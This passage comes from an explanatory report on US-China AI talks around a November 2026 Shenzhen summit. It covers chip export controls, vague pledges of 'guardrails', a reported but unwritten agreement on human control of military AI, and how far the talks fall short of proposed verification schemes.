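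Six days later, and three days before the presidents met, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. This was the opposite of the inducements in the published schedules. It may have been meant to gain leverage, or it may have been unrelated to the AI talks. China arrived with less access to compute than it had when it agreed to the dialogue.

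The meeting was in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Trump said afterwards that the two leaders wanted "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He repeated the next day that they would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not explain what these would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

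Bessent reported a more specific result, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found that no written statement released after the talks included this. Both states would give up something by keeping such a promise, so it is closer to a restraint than anything else the two governments have announced. Compliance would be extremely hard to check, because nobody has defined a major operation and an inspector would need access to military command systems to see whether an officer made a decision or merely approved a machine's recommendation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, who supports the idea, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless clear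 limits specified which decisions humans must make.

It is unclear whether the presidents' conversation was the exchange promised for November or whether officials also held a separate session, and whether the incident channel has opened. In what they have published so far, the two governments commit to talking and setting up the channel. Neither commits to declaring its chips, admitting monitors or capping a training run, so they have not reached the first stage of MIRI's schedule or Plan A. The testing practices that Bessent hoped to exchange would fit Belfield's early phases best, since these begin with evaluations and require no slowdown.

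The American position is also mixed. In Shenzhen, Trump spoke of guardrails but also said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Back in Washington, he said he wanted to sell China only older chips and would accept selling it none, though he recognised that China would then make its own. He also said he would not allow American companies to build data centres outside the United States. That restriction would make it difficult to use one of the stronger safeguards in MIRI's proposal, which is to move American chips to a neutral country.

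Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve talks, but Chan considers a grand bargain or an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump's confidence also makes concessions seem unnecessary. The presidents plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, shortly before their trade truce expires in January 2027. They have agreed to maintain the truce but haven't settled their disputes over chips and rare earths. Either dispute could disrupt the AI dialogue, which began as part of the trade talks.
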